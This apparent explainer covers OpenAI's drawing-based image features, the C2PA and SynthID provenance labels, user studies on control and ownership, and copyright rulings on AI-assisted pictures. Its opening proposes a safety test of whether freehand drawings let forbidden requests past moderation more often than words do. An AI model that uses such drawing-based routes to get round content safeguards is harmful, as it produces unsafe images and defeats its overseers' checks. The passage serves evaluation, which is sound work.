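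A more informative test would express each forbidden request in two ways, once entirely in words and once as a freehand drawing with a neutral prompt. If the system showed unsafe images equally often in both cases, drawings would add little risk. The testers would need drawings by people with different levels of skill, not clean tracings. They should also include harmless drawings that resemble forbidden ones, to measure how often the system wrongly blocks them.

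The September figures also predate Images 2.6. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that model, covering its capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. OpenAI says the earlier results apply only to a fixed set of prompts and to the models and safeguards it tested, so the 1.09% and 1.41% rates can't be assumed to apply to Images 2.6.

GIFs, which arrived with Images 2.6, are harder to moderate than still images because a movement can have a meaning that a single frame lacks. A figure with a raised arm may be about to wave or hit someone. When the model draws all the frames on one sheet, a monitor could in principle examine the whole sequence at once, but it would have to analyze the frames in order, not just check each one for forbidden objects.

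### C2PA and SynthID

The safety checks determine whether a user gets an image. OpenAI also applies two kinds of labels to finished images from Images 2.5, so that anyone who later comes across an image can find out where it came from.

C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. It is named after the group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, and can include the tool that made the image and later edits. The company that creates the record signs it digitally. The signature depends on both the record and the image data, so software that checks the signature can detect if someone has changed either one without signing again.

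SynthID is a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It slightly changes an image's pixels to form a pattern that a detector can recognise but people cannot see. OpenAI adds it to images made through ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

The two fail in different circumstances, which is why OpenAI combines them:

| What happens to the image | C2PA record | SynthID watermark |
|---|---|---|
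| Someone sends the original file | Stays | Stays |
| A website removes metadata on upload | Lost | Usually stays |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually stays |
| An app crops or compresses the image | Depends on the app | Designed to survive |
| Someone reworks the image heavily | Depends on the app | May become undetectable |

C2PA metadata can carry much more information than a SynthID watermark, but many social networks and messaging apps have removed metadata from uploaded pictures, often without the user noticing. SynthID lasts better because it is part of the picture, though it conveys little more than that an AI tool made the picture. A SynthID detector also has to estimate whether the watermark is present, while checking a C2PA signature gives a definite match or mismatch.

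Either label is good evidence that an image came from an AI tool, but the absence of both is weak evidence that it didn't, because the image may have lost its labels or come from a generator that never added any. OpenAI acknowledges that "there is no single solution to provenance".

The labels are even less informative about how much of an image a person contributed. Suppose one user types "a jacket" and another spends an hour drawing one with an unusual collar, which ChatGPT follows closely. Both images get the same watermark. A photographer who uploads a picture and asks ChatGPT to remove a lamp presumably gets it too, although nearly everything in the picture is their own work.

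A C2PA record could show somewhat more, since the standard allows it to list the source pictures, or "ingredients", that went into a new one. OpenAI doesn't mention recording Sketch drawings this way. Even if it did, the list would show only that the user had supplied a drawing, not whether the generator kept the collar. Anyone who needs to show their own contribution, for instance in a copyright dispute, would do better to keep the drawing and compare it with the result.

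## Who makes the picture: control and copyright

Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead on images, told Axios that the company hopes Sketch and the new templates will get people "more engaged in the process of creation" rather than passive. She also wants to move away from a single recognisable AI look. "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world," she said. OpenAI says in its launch announcement that the new features give users "more control over the creative process".

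Users may well conclude that drawing makes them the author of the picture, though Li didn't claim that it does. That conclusion needs two premises: that drawing gives the user more control over the result than typing does, and that more control makes the user more of an author. Researchers can test the first with experiments. The second depends partly on how people feel about their pictures and partly on the law.

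### Does drawing give more control than typing?

*SketchFlex* (2025) directly measures one kind of control, which is how well users can reproduce a reference picture. Twelve people, most of them postgraduate students, tried to do this with three tools that ran the same image model. With the first, they could only type. With the second, they painted rough coloured regions and wrote a prompt for each. The third, SketchFlex itself, also suggested prompts and turned each rough region into a precise outline that the user could move or resize.

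The researchers then compared each object's area in the reference picture with its area in the participant's picture:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both shapes cover}}{\text{area that at least one shape covers}}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. A perfect match scores 1, and shapes that don't overlap score 0. If an object has the right size and shape but only half of it is in the right place, the score is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

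| Tool | Simple scene | Complex scene | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing only | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Rough regions with prompts | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| SketchFlex | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Rough regions helped, but not hugely. For objects of the right size and shape, the overall scores correspond to an overlap of about 48% with typing, 59% with regions and 70% with SketchFlex. In the complex scene, SketchFlex's lead over plain regions wasn't statistically significant. Everyone used the tools in the same order, starting with typing, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

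Drawing also seems to make some intentions easier to express. Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, asked 30 designers and design students to change one picture until it matched another. Each participant tried typing, pen marks, and both together. They rated pen marks and the combination above typing for expressing what they wanted, especially sizes and spatial relations, and rated the combination highest. Typing worked better for overall style and familiar things. One participant would rather write "golden retriever" than draw one, because the AI can depict the dog from its name.

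This study is better evidence for Markup than for Sketch, because the participants were changing existing pictures. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) tested drawing from a blank canvas in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*. Nine design students looked for ideas for app mascots by typing, by drawing, or by drawing and adding short tags. They found it harder to express their intentions by drawing alone than by typing. The researchers' statistical model estimated a 95% probability of a real disadvantage for the direction of their ideas and 98% for the scope. Drawing with tags did not differ reliably from typing.

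The tool used an old version of Stable Diffusion with ControlNet and a hidden prompt that called for new details, so some loss of control was part of the design. Still, someone who sends Sketch's ready-made prompt unchanged is in a similar position to the students without tags.

*Less Redraw, More Explore* (Zhao, Rees and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing something like Sketch. Thirty people, mostly without much drawing experience, drew with a laptop trackpad, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 turned their drawings into paintings. The participants rated this plain version 4.83 out of 7 for communicating what they wanted. One person drew an ice cream with a chocolate flake but kept getting an apple with a stalk.

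Only three of the 30 people preferred the plain version. Ten preferred one that also offered redrawn sketches based on the finished image, and 17 preferred one that could add objects to an unfinished drawing. No one made pictures by typing, so the study can't show whether drawing gave them more control than typing would have.

There is even less evidence for Li's hope that people will make more individual pictures. Wadinambiarachchi's students sketched their own mascots on paper after looking at the AI images. They produced 68 ideas after drawing, 55 after typing and 54 after drawing with tags, but the results on how varied those ideas were are inconclusive. In *ControlGUI* (2025), people designing app screens rated the variety of results at 4.59 out of 7 with a tool that accepts rough layouts, compared with 3.56 for prompts alone. But more variety for one designer doesn't mean that different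 ChatGPT users' pictures will look less alike.

None of these studies used Images 2.5 or 2.6. The newest OpenAI model they used is GPT-Image-1, which is discontinued. Newer models probably interpret drawings better, but they also follow written prompts better, so the advantage of drawing could have grown or shrunk.

### Feeling like the author

*Vibe Interventions* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. Control, familiarity and personal effort can all contribute to this feeling, and drawing plausibly involves all three. But control doesn't always make people feel like authors. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people tried a creative AI tool with controls such as clarifying questions and prompt refinement. Their average ratings on a five-point scale were 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership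 and 2.75 for authorship. The exact gaps mean little because the group was small and there were large differences between people.

People can also feel strong ownership of things they couldn't have made alone. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, a 2026 survey, asked people whether they could have done certain tasks without AI. For tasks they felt strong ownership of, 42% answered "definitely yes", compared with 63% for tasks they felt little ownership of.

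Zhao's participants felt more like equal partners with the AI when it added objects to their drawings, rating this 4.97 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.30 for the plain version. Their ratings for enjoyment and absorption didn't differ significantly, so these results are not good evidence for Li's claim about engagement. The AI also did more of the drawing when it added objects, so feeling like a partner is a poor measure of how much of the picture someone made.

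### What the US Copyright Office protects

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that, with current technology, a person who makes a picture with AI doesn't become its author through prompts alone. US copyright protects a person's original expression but not the ideas behind it. The Office treats a prompt as instructions that convey ideas, and says the AI system mostly determines how the picture expresses them.

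To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday paper. The prompt was long, but it left out the cat's breed, pose and expression, so Gemini supplied them. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that revising a prompt many times doesn't strengthen a user's claim to copyright. It compares this to rolling dice again until a good result comes up, and effort alone doesn't earn copyright. The Office thinks the claim is even weaker when the system rewrites the prompt internally. OpenAI's general models do this when they call the image model through the Responses API.

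A drawing is different because it can already contain protected expression. If a person puts their own copyrightable work into a generator and that work is still perceptible in the output, they are the author of at least that part.

The Copyright Office's example is "Rose Enigma", by the artist Kris Kashtanova. Kashtanova drew a masklike face with roses and gave the drawing to an image generator, with a prompt for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The generated image kept the mask's outline, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of stems and rosebuds, and the four leaves.

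The Copyright Office registered the picture in March 2023, but only for "unaltered human pictorial authorship that is clearly perceptible" and separable from the rest. Kashtanova had given up any claim to the AI's contributions, such as the lighting and the realistic lips and rosebuds.

In December 2023, the Office's review board refused to register another picture, "Suryast". The applicant had given an AI app a photograph and asked for a version in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The photograph wasn't clearly visible in the result, and the board found that the applicant had too little creative control over how the app made the picture.

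### A lighthouse keeper and a stick figure

The following two cases are invented. They apply the Office's reasoning, which courts don't have to follow.

Suppose someone draws a lighthouse keeper with a hooked nose, a patched coat and a gull on his shoulder, surrounded by a spiral of rope. They ask Sketch for an oil painting, and the result keeps the face, the patches and the curve of the rope nearly as drawn. The user keeps the copyright in the original drawing. They probably also have a copyright in the parts of the painting that came from it, and perhaps in how those parts fit together with the AI's additions. They don't own the brushwork or the stormy light that the AI added. Another person could use similar light, but copying the keeper could infringe the user's copyright.

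Suppose someone draws a stick figure with one arm raised beside a triangle, and asks for a photo of a hiker waving next to a tent. ChatGPT's image succeeds as a picture based on a rough drawing, because it keeps the objects and the layout. But none of the user's lines are visible in it. The idea of a hiker waving next to a tent remains, but copyright doesn't protect ideas. The arrangement probably doesn't help either, since the Copyright Office generally won't register a selection of only two or three elements.

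The second user controlled what the picture shows but is probably not the author of any of it, because under US law only control over the expression in the finished picture counts toward authorship. This puts beginners at a disadvantage. A generator that replaces their crooked lines with convincing shapes gives them a better picture, but it may also remove the only part they could have claimed copyright in.

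Users can sometimes add authorship later. The Office says that tools for changing selected regions can let people control individual creative elements, but that it must judge each case separately. In 2023, OpenAI and other companies and organisations told the Office that copyright should protect a result if the user's edits contribute new authorship. A careful outline drawn in Markup might count as authorship if it remains visible in the picture, but typing "make the tent green" is much more like a prompt.

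### Later rulings and a different view in China

*Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture that he said an AI system had made without any human involvement. The lower-court ruling that copyright requires a human author therefore stands, though the Supreme Court didn't endorse it by declining to hear the case. The ruling doesn't settle how much a person has to contribute, so it gives the lighthouse keeper's creator little guidance.

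A Chinese court has been more generous to people who write prompts. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture made with Stable Diffusion and that the program's user was the picture's author. The court found that his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual achievement. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow this ruling, but its reasoning could help the person with the stick figure if they spent an evening refining the hiker. The US Copyright Office would probably see those refinements as repeated attempts at a chance result, not as authorship.

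### The artists behind the training data

Axios raises a different objection, that developers trained image generators on real artists' work, "usually without consent or compensation". Its reviewer enjoys using the tools to make soccer cards and colouring pages, but has friends who now compete with systems built partly on unpaid creative work. Axios presents Li's remarks about engagement as the other side of the argument, but in the published quotes she talks about what users can do with Sketch and does not address whether the artists consented or were paid.

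A user's drawing can't resolve this objection because the training happened before the user drew anything. If the artists had a fair complaint about the training, they still have one when a user supplies the composition. The model also still uses what it learned from other people's pictures. In the lighthouse painting, the user contributed the keeper and the rope, but the brushwork and light came from the model's training. In the hiker image, nearly everything visible came from that training.

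A user who draws an original composition is probably less likely to get an image that closely resembles an existing picture. But an artist can object to a model being trained on their work without payment, even if no image ever looks like it. Consent or payment would address that complaint directly.

The Copyright Office also treats training as a separate issue from authorship, and left it to another part of its study. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) describes a UK ruling that Stability AI had infringed trademarks in generated pictures, and a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic after a judge found that it had stored more than seven million pirated books. Neither case decides whether OpenAI needed artists' permission to train its image models. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026), a roundup for an organisation that represents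 copyright owners, reports that plaintiffs, mostly music publishers, were still filing AI lawsuits in the US that month.
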